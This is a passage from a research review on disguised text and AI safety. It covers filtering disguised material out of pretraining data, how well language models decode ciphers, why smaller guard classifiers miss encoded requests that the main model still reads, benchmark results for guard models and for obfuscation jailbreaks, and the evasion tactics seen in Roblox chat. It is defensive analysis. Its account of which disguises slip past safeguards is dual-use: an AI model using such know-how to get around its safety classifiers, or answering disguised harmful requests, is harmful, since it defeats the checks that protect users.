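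They attribute this to absorption. Training on labeled stories develops useful features in the reserved part of the model, and the model then uses those features on similar unlabeled stories. Because the features already help predict the text, training puts less pressure on the model to develop them elsewhere.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model still learns from text left unlabeled. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving some of it unlabeled. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabeled (144 million tokens), the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it is about 0.007. Plain filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from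 everything the filter misses.

In the largest model in this test, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage was lower in larger models than in smaller ones, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. In a further test on Wikipedia, the method removed biology knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did at the same level of general performance, but it used about 5% more computation.

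In the story experiments, labels were missing at random. An unlabeled Spanish story used the same words as a labeled one, so the model could easily handle both with the same features. The model would use those features for a story in ROT13 only if it had learned to connect ROT13 with plain text.

Some results from Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption can extend to related words. In one model, they routed only the token for "California" with a space before it. The tokens most strongly tied to the reserved part then included "California" without the space, the fragment "Californ", and names such as Oregon and Sacramento. Routing "pineapple" might also tie "p1neapple" to the reserved part, if the model has seen "p1neapple" often enough to associate the two.

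This would make gradient routing most useful where disguised text is most dangerous. When a model connects the disguise to the plain word, what it learns from the disguised text can transfer to plain text, but absorption can also move that knowledge into the part of the model that developers delete. If the model doesn't make the connection, neither transfer nor absorption should happen, and the knowledge would remain available to users who write in the disguise. Nobody has tested either prediction.

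*DETER* keeps the filter but also adjusts the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. In a model with about a billion parameters, adding this step raised the fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million. It also made the model worse at medical text outside the sample, so it might counteract some of what the model learns from documents the filter misses, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't test disguised documents.

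Other methods that depend on labels are more sensitive to labeling errors. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that combined a useful trait with an unwanted one, such as flattery. To most examples they added an instruction requesting the unwanted trait, so that the model would show it only when asked. They left the instruction off a small set of clean examples. The unwanted trait appeared much more often when flawed examples got into the clean set, but mistaking clean examples for flawed ones made little difference.

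### What released models reveal

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but the model's vocabulary can offer clues. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses the same type of tokenizer as GPT-5, and anyone can examine its embeddings. Several Chinese spam phrases, including some that advertise adult websites, have their own tokens in the vocabulary. This shows only that the phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, and that text may differ from the models' training data.

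Asking the models what the tokens mean provides better evidence. A model receives only a token's number, so it can't know what the token stands for unless it saw that token in training. GPT-5 correctly identified one of the tokens as Chinese text about watching something, and seemed to understand that it referred to explicit videos. In a test of 50 unusual Chinese tokens, OpenAI's models recognized some reliably and others not at all. Claude 4 translated all 50, so the phrases weren't hard to understand.

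GPT-5's training data therefore very probably included at least some phrases from adult spam, but not necessarily the websites themselves. The models tended to recognize phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the matching files there are spam and others are blocklists for content moderation, so a model may have learned a phrase from a blocklist. The phrases are also openly worded Chinese, so they are evidence of gaps in filtering but not of successful disguise.

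Skills that a model keeps after filtering are harder to trace. As Constantin reported, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after the company removed cyberattack material from its training data. Disguised text could have contributed to that skill, but nothing published shows that it did. General programming ability and plainly worded material that the filter missed are at least as likely to explain it.

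### The cost of never seeing the material

Removing every trace of a subject can make a model worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford cite Longpre and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models trained on less toxic text were less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. Such models can also be harder to train to refuse toxic requests.

The result was different for medical knowledge. After training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model, whose medical tokens had been replaced, refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing often consists of familiar words, so to recognize it a model has to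 learn what they mean in combination.

As with toxic language, a model can learn the coded meaning of a familiar word like "hedgehog" only from examples of the coded use. Developers often build safety classifiers on pretrained language models, so filtering every coded post out of the pretraining data could leave a classifier with less knowledge of the code.

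## How well language models decode disguised text

Even after developers filter a code out of a model's training data, the model may still be able to decode it in at least three ways. The code may appear often enough in the remaining training text that the model decodes it much as it would translate French. The model may have learned the rule and apply it letter by letter. Or it may infer an unfamiliar rule from examples in the prompt. Defenders can list the codes that are common on the web and test their classifiers on each one, but models may also decode rules that users invent themselves, which no list can cover.

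### Codes that are common on the web

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 2 turns "pineapple" into "rkpgcrrng", and ROT13 is a shift of 13. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts and asked the models to decode them. They gave the models the shift and one solved example but didn't ask for intermediate steps.

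GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with any other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

The shifts that GPT-4 could decode (1, 3 and 13) are also the three most common in C4, a filtered web corpus. Forum users hide spoilers in ROT13, which is a shift of 13, Julius Caesar is known for using a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher. ROT13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. GPT-4's accuracy on a shift of 2 was 2%, so it evidently wasn't applying a general rule, which would have worked for any shift. Tokenization doesn't explain the failure, because both models could spell more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words.

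Decoding accuracy doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is on the web. ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The paper explains such errors with Bayes' rule:

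P(plain text | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | plain text) × P(plain text).

For someone who applies the rule perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every sentence but one, so how common the sentence is doesn't matter. A model that applies the rule imperfectly still has several candidates and tends to choose the most ordinary wording. In ROT13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with improbable words in scrambled order. Such a model is therefore most likely to make mistakes on the rare technical terms in a coded message.

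### Working letter by letter

A model can decode text more accurately if it writes out its steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. Its accuracy was zero for most shifts when it answered directly, but its average accuracy rose to 32% when the prompt told it to decode one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic didn't limit its accuracy.

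GPT-4's errors on shift ciphers suggest that it decoded them partly by reasoning and partly from memory. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25. We would expect this if the model occasionally miscounted and sometimes took the shorter way around the alphabet, going forward one letter instead of back 25. But accuracy also peaked at 13, the shift that needs the most counting by that method, probably because GPT-4 remembered ROT13 from training. It also decoded common words correctly far more often than nonsense strings, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was.

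Even a low error rate per letter makes errors likely in longer texts. If GPT-4 had the same independent chance of getting each letter right, 32% accuracy on seven-letter words would mean about 85% accuracy per letter (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32). Even at 99% per letter, only about 55% of 60-letter sentences would be decoded without errors. Many of the rest would still be understandable, because a few wrong letters rarely hide the meaning.

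Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, depend much less on familiar codes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It decoded ordinary sentences about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13, but did worse with 12 when the sentences were less predictable. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the answer was. *CipherBank* (2025) also found a significant gap between chat models and reasoning models in decryption.

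o1-preview used far more tokens on rare shifts than on common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same for both. So a reasoning model may need more computation to read an unfamiliar code but still be able to read it.

### A test of nine ciphers

The broadest test on harmless text is *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* by Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025). They encrypted each of 501 texts, including news headlines, quotations and passages of Shakespeare, in nine ways. The models had to identify the method and recover the original text.

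The table shows the share of texts that each of three of the seven models decoded exactly when the prompt included one solved example of each cipher. OpenAI's o4-mini is a small reasoning model. The token column compares the length of the encrypted text with the original, measured with GPT-4's tokenizer.

| Cipher | What "pineapple" becomes | Tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
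| Caesar (shift of 3) | slqhdssoh | 2.5 times | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | krmvzkkov | 2.4 times | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse code | .--. .. -. and so on | 6.9 times | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon (five As and Bs per letter) | ABBBBABAAAABBAB and so on | 7.9 times | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (reordered letters) | paeieplnp | 2.3 times | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (shifts set by a keyword) | hmpveizpc | 2.4 times | 3% | 3% | 3% |
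| Playfair (letter pairs in a keyed grid) | xpvyboqirv | 2.3 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other two methods were the modern cipher AES and a simple version of RSA, and no model decoded more than 1% of either. The AES result is not very informative, because nobody can read the text without the key. The models also had no keyword for Vigenère or Playfair, so those rows measure codebreaking more than reading. Bacon and the rail fence need no secret key, so the failures there are more informative about how well the models read disguised text.

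Maskey and colleagues attribute the models' failure on the Bacon cipher to its rarity online and the length of its output. Texts that averaged 96 tokens in plain English averaged 760 in Bacon. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Morse code is nearly as long and the models read it well. The rail fence cipher adds no more tokens than the Caesar cipher, yet they all failed on it.

The test's limit on answer length may have contributed. It allowed 1,536 tokens per answer, only about twice the length of an average Bacon text, so a model that copied out the As and Bs while decoding them could have run out of space before it finished. This may have hurt o4-mini in particular if its reasoning counted toward the limit.

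Exact-match scores also miss partial successes. Without examples, GPT-4o decoded only 12% of the Atbash texts perfectly, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.51 to the originals, while completely wrong answers score about 0.19. However, similarity can be high even when the most important word is wrong. GPT-4o-mini turned "patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" and scored 0.95 for the whole sentence. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, as one about "the construction of blue box9" and scored 0.70.

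### Can a model read a code it has never seen?

Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decode text only when it is disguised by a method that occurs in their training data, and that they can't generalize to arbitrary letter substitutions. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) repeats the claim but isn't independent support for it. Its scores for the easier ciphers on 78 harmless texts are identical to those in the table, so the table's figures may also come from this smaller set.

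McCoy and colleagues measured how often each cipher appears online, but this paper didn't, so its argument relies on plausible guesses about which ciphers are rare. Its results also point to a weaker conclusion. Atbash is less common than Caesar, and GPT-4o mostly failed on it, but o4-mini did almost equally well on both. The paper itself takes this as a sign that reasoning models generalize better to new substitutions.

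Testing the claim properly requires a rule that can't have been in the training data. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made such rules by randomly pairing tokens, so that "pineapple" might become "window" wherever it appeared. They applied these swaps to a share of the words in tasks such as judging whether a product review was favorable. The model saw solved examples with the swaps applied, then a new case. In a control version, each occurrence of a swapped word got a new random substitute, so there was no rule to find.

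With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly when the swaps were consistent and 64.7% when they weren't. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four tasks, consistent swaps gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations, usually by five percentage points or less. The swaps were random, so memory can't explain the difference, and the models must have inferred something from the examples.

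They may not have recovered the original words, though. If "window" replaces "love", it will appear mostly in favorable reviews, and a model can learn that "window" indicates a favorable review without connecting it to "love". Fang and colleagues looked for evidence inside Llama using Logit Lens, which turns the network's intermediate calculations into guesses about the next word. As the examples went on, the deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original word where the original belonged. This trend did not appear with inconsistent swaps. The team calls this evidence promising but weak, and it would also fit a model that had only learned where "window" tends to appear.

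Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained a small network from scratch to recover individual letters from text encrypted with random letter substitutions, showing it each coded letter followed by its solution. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible substitutions, so the network had practically no chance of seeing the same one twice. It learned to decode new ones slightly better than a simple program that looked up the letters already solved and guessed the rest from letter frequencies. It also decoded random strings of letters, though it needed more examples. Large language models use the same type of network, but training on web text may not teach them this skill.

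Even a recent model can fail to decode disguised text when the prompt contains too little to reveal the rule. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of texts in ten languages, including German, Hindi and Turkish, and told GPT-5.1 that the results were newly discovered languages. In one test, they told it to decipher the text before translating it. Its reconstructions scored below 5 in every language on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. It often guessed that the hidden language was English. Bafna and colleagues allow that a model with more text, more specific instructions or suitable training might succeed.

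GPT-5.1 could partly translate the scrambled text without breaking the code. When the prompt supplied word meanings, grammar notes and three translated examples, its English translations scored 42 on a measure of character overlap, compared with 26 without that help and 61 for text in the original languages. The translations were still too poor for practical use.

These results suggest that models have difficulty reading a single message in an unfamiliar cipher without a key or examples, but they don't support a flat rule that models read only codes from their training data. A user who wants a model to understand can supply the key or examples. For instance, the user can explain in one sentence that "hedgehog" means pineapple, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

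### When the model remembers the original

A correct answer to a disguised question doesn't prove that a model decoded the question. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, using 40 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. Twenty had been online for years, and 20 were from March 2025, after the release of all five models tested. The researchers garbled the problems at ten levels of severity by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end.

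At a garbling level of 0.3, where 1 is the maximum, the models' accuracy fell by 5% on the old problems and by 49% on the new ones. Above 0.7, they solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and the new ones in none of 900. Four researchers with strong programming skills judged that they couldn't understand any of the problems above 0.5.

The new problems were harder even before the garbling, which could explain part of the difference between 122 successes and none, but probably not all of it. In some cases the text no longer contained enough information to solve the problem. For example, all five models solved a problem that had been reduced to "Given a signed 32-bit integ", evidently because they recognized a well-known exercise about reversing the digits of an integer.

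The team also wrote a variant of a famous problem. The original asks for the combined median of two sorted lists of numbers, and the variant asked for the separate medians of two unsorted lists. All five models answered the original question. A model that relies on memory in this way can misread a disguised message that resembles something familiar.

In a cipher test, a model that decodes the first few words of a famous quotation can likewise recite the rest from memory. In the test by Maskey and colleagues, GPT-4o, when given no examples, decoded 34% of quotations exactly but only 16% of social media posts. Memorization could explain the gap, although the quotations may also have been shorter or more simply worded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on both, with 40% of quotations and 39% of posts. ChatGPT and Claude wrote much of the other text in the test, and language models' text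 tends to be predictable, which also makes it easier to guess.

### Designing a cleaner test

A test of whether a model can read leetspeak about gardening should use new sentences, so that the model can't recite them, and some should contain words that are hard to guess from context. A model could guess from "I planted a" that "p1n3appl3" is a plant, so other sentences should put a word such as "umbrella" or "trombone" in its place. The test should also include the same questions in plain spelling, because a model that doesn't know how to grow pineapples will fail questions about them even if it decodes the word.

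A control with no recoverable rule, like the inconsistent swaps that Fang and colleagues used, shows how well the model can do by guessing. Comparing a common rule with an equally difficult rare one, such as letter shifts of 13 and 12, shows how much familiarity matters. Researchers should report whether the model had the key, solved examples, room to write out its steps and the ability to run code, since each can change the score. Scoring the disguised word separately from the rest of the sentence prevents a fluent answer about a "blue box" from counting as a near success.

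Enciphering a text can help keep models from answering from memory. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) uses ciphers this way to test whether models can work out a language's grammatical features from sample sentences, rather than recognizing the language and recalling facts about it. Across 127 languages, enciphering the samples cut the share that Google's Gemma 4 could identify from 64% to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still identified 3–4%, all well-known European languages such as Italian, so whether a cipher blocks recognition is worth checking.

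When recognition was not a factor, the examples in the prompt clearly affected accuracy. Gemma 4's accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points when the prompt contained 128 sentences with English translations instead of 16. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

### How the older figures have aged

The scores from 2023 to 2025 are now a poor guide to how well the strongest models decode text, at least for standard encodings. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages in Base64 and 53 to 55 of 56 in hexadecimal, another common way to write data as text.

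The near-zero scores on Vigenère are also outdated, because current models can do much more when they work as agents that write and run programs. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the source code of 49 real cryptographic schemes with known practical weaknesses, and the models broke between 65% and 86% of them. Some of these successes may have relied on memory of published attacks, but the successful attacks that the team examined often exploited different weaknesses or new variants of the known ones. An agent that can do this could presumably decode a shift cipher or a Bacon text with a few lines of code, avoiding the slips that models make when they work letter by letter.

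Nobody seems to have repeated the nine-cipher test on the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't known how well they read Bacon or rail fence text without running code. Running code doesn't help with code words. GPT-4 could already interpret most established algospeak, but even a much stronger model needs enough context to work out what a newly invented term stands for.

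## Why deployed safety classifiers miss text that the model can read

A language model's safety classifier often can't read disguised text that the model reads easily, because the classifier is usually much smaller and its developers train it mostly on plainly worded English examples.

### Mismatched generalization

A language model learns from an enormous variety of web text. Its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples, so the model has many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. If the model learned Base64 from the web, it can follow a request in Base64, but it has probably never seen an example of refusing one. They distinguish this from competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training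 to refuse.

A separate classifier can have the same gap in its training, and it may also be unable to decode the text. Suppose a developer forbids questions about pineapples, and a user asks, "How do I grow a cvarnccyr?" The main model can decode ROT13, so it reads the word as "pineapple". A small classifier processes the word as a few unfamiliar fragments in an ordinary gardening question and labels the message safe. It would block the same question in plain language, but here it judges the surface form. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) calls this the "decode gap".

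Making the main model larger can widen the gap between what it can read and what its safeguards catch. When Wei and colleagues sent Base64 requests to GPT-3.5, it mostly failed to understand them and so gave almost no harmful answers. GPT-4 understood them and answered some. Both models are outdated, but the same can happen whenever a model learns to read a new kind of text before its safety training covers it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

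A classifier as capable as the main model could take about as much compute to run. Fairoze and colleagues (2026) start from an impossibility result that limits faster classifiers: no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate every harmful prompt from every harmless one. Some prompts will therefore always get past a small classifier, though the result doesn't imply that it must miss any particular disguise.

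### Input classifiers, output classifiers and refusals

A disguised request can meet three safeguards, and it doesn't affect them equally.

| Safeguard | What it reads | Effect of a disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | Misses the request if it can't read the disguise |
| The model's own refusal training | The message, with the model's full reading ability | May fail even though the model understands the request |
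| Output classifier | The reply, sometimes with the conversation before it | Little effect if the reply is in plain words |

If the model answers the ROT13 question with "Cut the top off a ripe pineapple", an output classifier can recognize the subject without decoding anything. It can't do this if the reply is also in ROT13, or if the user and the model both call pineapples "hedgehogs".

Suppose an input classifier catches 2% of disguised requests and an output classifier catches 80% of the replies. If their errors are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.98 × 0.2, or 80.4%, so the input classifier adds only 0.4 percentage points. If the replies are disguised too and the output classifier catches only 2% of them, the total falls to about 4%.

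Using both kinds of classifier can work well in practice. Xin and colleagues found in 2026 that at least one of the two caught nearly every jailbreak they tested, a jailbreak being a prompt designed to make a model answer something it should refuse. But this doesn't show that the classifiers interpreted the prompts correctly, because they may have been reacting to features of those particular attacks that a new one would lack.

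Replies also tend to be harder to classify than prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, replies from four models, and those models' reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes before its answer. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, next best on replies and worst on reasoning traces. Allen AI's WildGuard had an F1 score of 86% on prompts, 70% on replies and 60% on reasoning traces. The best guard on replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, varied much less, scoring 88%, 86% and 84%.

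A reasoning model may decode a disguised request and write it out in plain language as it works. A classifier could then check that version, but the low scores on reasoning traces show that many guards aren't yet good at checking such text. The scores combine results for all prompts, so they don't measure how well the guards handled disguised ones.

### Text the guard can't read and text it reads but allows

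When a disguised prompt gets past a guard, the guard may have failed to recover its meaning, or it may have recovered the meaning and still labeled the prompt safe. More training on which prompts to block could correct the second failure but not the first. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart in the guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain English and in 19 disguised forms. The test had three steps:

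1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the guard's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain English.
2. They applied the same probe, without retraining it, while the guard processed the disguised prompts. If the probe still worked, the guard's internal activity presumably carried the prompt's meaning.
3. They compared the probe's result with the guard's own verdict on each prompt.

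On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts, probably because the guards couldn't read them. Each guard is a modified version of a general-purpose model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of those original models couldn't decode 12 of the 19 forms at all, and the other couldn't decode 14. But the probe didn't work reliably on ciphers, so Zhang and colleagues count these cases as unmeasured rather than concluding that the guards didn't understand them.

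The clearest evidence of a guard reading a prompt and still allowing it came from text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard and WildGuard blocked most of these prompts, but in about 8 of 100 cases for Llama Guard and 7 of 100 for WildGuard, the probe detected harmful content and the guard labeled the prompt safe. These estimates are rough, ranging from 2 to 16 in 100 depending on which prompts the team used to train the probe.

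An early version of the analysis gave a much more dramatic result, in which Llama Guard seemed to understand 77 of 100 harmful prompts in a letter-shift cipher but blocked none of them. But the model it was built from couldn't decode that cipher, so the probe was probably responding to some surface feature of the text, such as length, which differed between the harmful and harmless prompts both before and after encoding.

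With an ordinary significance test, the probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 forms for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. After the team controlled for length and other problems, only three remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. Any claim that a guard model represents the meaning of a coded message needs similar checks.

The team found little sign that guards block disguised text simply because it looks odd. In one case, the guard blocked 25 of the 100 disguised harmful prompts, compared with 45 of the 100 harmless prompts in plain English.

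With one simple change of characters, one of the two guards blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and the other blocked none, so a good result for one guard is weak evidence that another will do well.

### Ten guards on familiar and new prompts

A guard can fail on unfamiliar text even when there is nothing to decode. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The guards should have blocked 935 of the prompts and allowed the other 510. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were new.

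Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have been trained on some of the public prompts or fitted too closely to their typical wording.

The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable, however, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labels nearly everything safe would therefore do much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming it was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets. Young gives separate figures for nine of the ten guards.

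| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
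| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

On this estimate, the large drops for Qwen3Guard and the next four guards are real. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears, because that guard caught few harmful prompts in either set.

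Qwen3Guard's fall to 33.8% shows that a high score on familiar prompts can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, and disguised text is unfamiliar to most guards. The fall doesn't measure how well Qwen3Guard handles disguised text, because the new prompts were in plain English. Many presented a request as business or academic research, and the study gives no separate result for encoded or obfuscated prompts.

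Some of the drop may also reflect disagreement about what a guard should block. In one of the new prompts, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. The study treats this as attempted manipulation, but a guard trained to detect violence or hacking is unlikely to flag it.

Larger guards weren't always more accurate. LlamaGuard-3-1B was 59.9% accurate overall, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Young suggests that smaller guards may be less prone to memorizing their training examples. But the smaller guard also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, so at least part of its advantage came from flagging more prompts, harmful or not. The test doesn't show whether a larger guard would be better at decoding.

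Two of the guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Guards built from chat models can evidently revert to following instructions. Disguised prompts often include an instruction to decode them, which might cause the same failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding such instructions to plain text, and found that they had little effect on how their two guards classified it.

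### Seven models with no guard in front

Testing a model without any classifier shows how well its refusal training copes with disguised text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters this way, giving each model 50 prompts from each of five families of attack. Another model judged whether each response was harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table shows the share judged harmful or partly harmful.

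| Family | All seven models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 62.3% | 56% and 72% |
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 53.4% | 18% and 94% |
| Role-play | 14.0% | 2% and 62% |
| Attempts to cancel the model's instructions | 8.0% | 0% and 36% |
| Direct requests | 7.7% | 0% and 46% |

Obfuscation was the most consistent family, with a rate above 50% for every model. Hypothetical framing had higher rates on three models but much lower rates on some others. The obfuscation prompts included leetspeak, encodings, ciphers and other languages. The paper doesn't give separate results for each kind, so one or two could account for much of the total.

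Most of these responses were only partly harmful, a label that covers incomplete or heavily qualified answers. The judge rated 7.1% of the responses to obfuscated prompts fully harmful, or about 25 out of 350. It gave that rating to about 45 responses across all five families, so obfuscation accounted for more than half and would still rank first if only fully harmful responses counted, though the numbers are small.

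Nobody has yet validated the judge against careful human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the judge did. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each response. It was also the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. The ranking of the families is more believable than the 62.3% figure, but the judge's errors could affect the ranking too if it is less accurate on garbled replies than on ordinary ones.

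An automatic judge can be misleading. An earlier, rule-based scoring method counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. By this measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, which made Meta's newer model look much less safe. With the model-based judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

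One cause was that the phrases on the list had straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote refusals such as "I can’t" with a curly one, so the rules missed them. Niloy and Rahaman found at least 49 such refusals among the model's responses that had been counted as successes. With 250 prompts per model, these alone added almost 20 percentage points to its success rate, most of the 24-point gap. The rules also counted many confused decoding attempts as successes if they were long enough.

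The scoring program had failed the way a blocklist does when it misses a look-alike letter, although nobody was trying to fool it. Confused replies are a particular problem in tests of disguised text, because a model that misreads a cipher may write a long, harmless answer about something else. A judge has to distinguish that answer from both a refusal and a useful reply.

### Evasion in Roblox chat

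Laboratory tests use disguises that researchers have chosen. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) instead studied what people write in public chat on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. People write these messages to each other, so no language model has to decode them, but the automated moderation has the same task as a classifier guarding a chatbot.

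Researchers recorded the chat windows of four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks, which appeared in about 4% of the messages.

To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 of the users who had already had at least seven messages masked, stopping when they no longer found new techniques. They identified six kinds of evasion. The examples in the table use "pineapple" as a hypothetical banned word.

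| Kind of evasion | Example |
|---|---|
| Splitting a message over several lines | "pine", then "apple" in the next message |
| Rewording or reformatting the message | "the fruit I like is pineapple" after "I like pineapple" |
| Altered spelling | "pynapple" |
| Code word or abbreviation | "PA" |
| Leetspeak | "p1neapple" |
| Probing | Several variants in a row to see which one appears |

Splitting a message was the most frequent of the six kinds of evasion in this sample, but the audit doesn't give counts for any of them, so the size of the difference is unknown. The sample also can't show how common evasion is across Roblox, because the researchers chose users whose messages the system had often masked.

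Some altered spellings in the data are errors rather than attempts at evasion. Many Roblox users are children who are still learning to spell, and the text-recognition software sometimes misread characters, such as by reading hash marks as "H" or "4". The evidence of evasion is stronger when a user sees a message masked and immediately tries another version. Users did this repeatedly, and the hash marks helped them by showing which attempts had failed. A chatbot gives its users similar feedback when it refuses one version of a request and answers another.

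Unlike leetspeak or a cipher, splitting a message across several lines can get it past a classifier even with ordinary spelling, because the meaning becomes clear only when someone reads the lines together. Kaushik and Hasan attribute many of the misses to moderation that judges messages one at a time. They also warn that checking continuous conversations for millions of users would require far more computing power.

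Even a large model with more context made many mistakes. To find unsafe conversations in the full dataset, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and gave it blocks of 50 messages. On a human-labeled sample, it caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 32% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe.

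## Undoing or detecting the disguise before classification

Before text reaches a filter or classifier, developers can normalize some disguised text into plain words. They can also flag text that has statistical patterns typical of encoded text, without decoding it. Neither method needs a large model, but both work only on disguises that change the characters.

### The normalization steps

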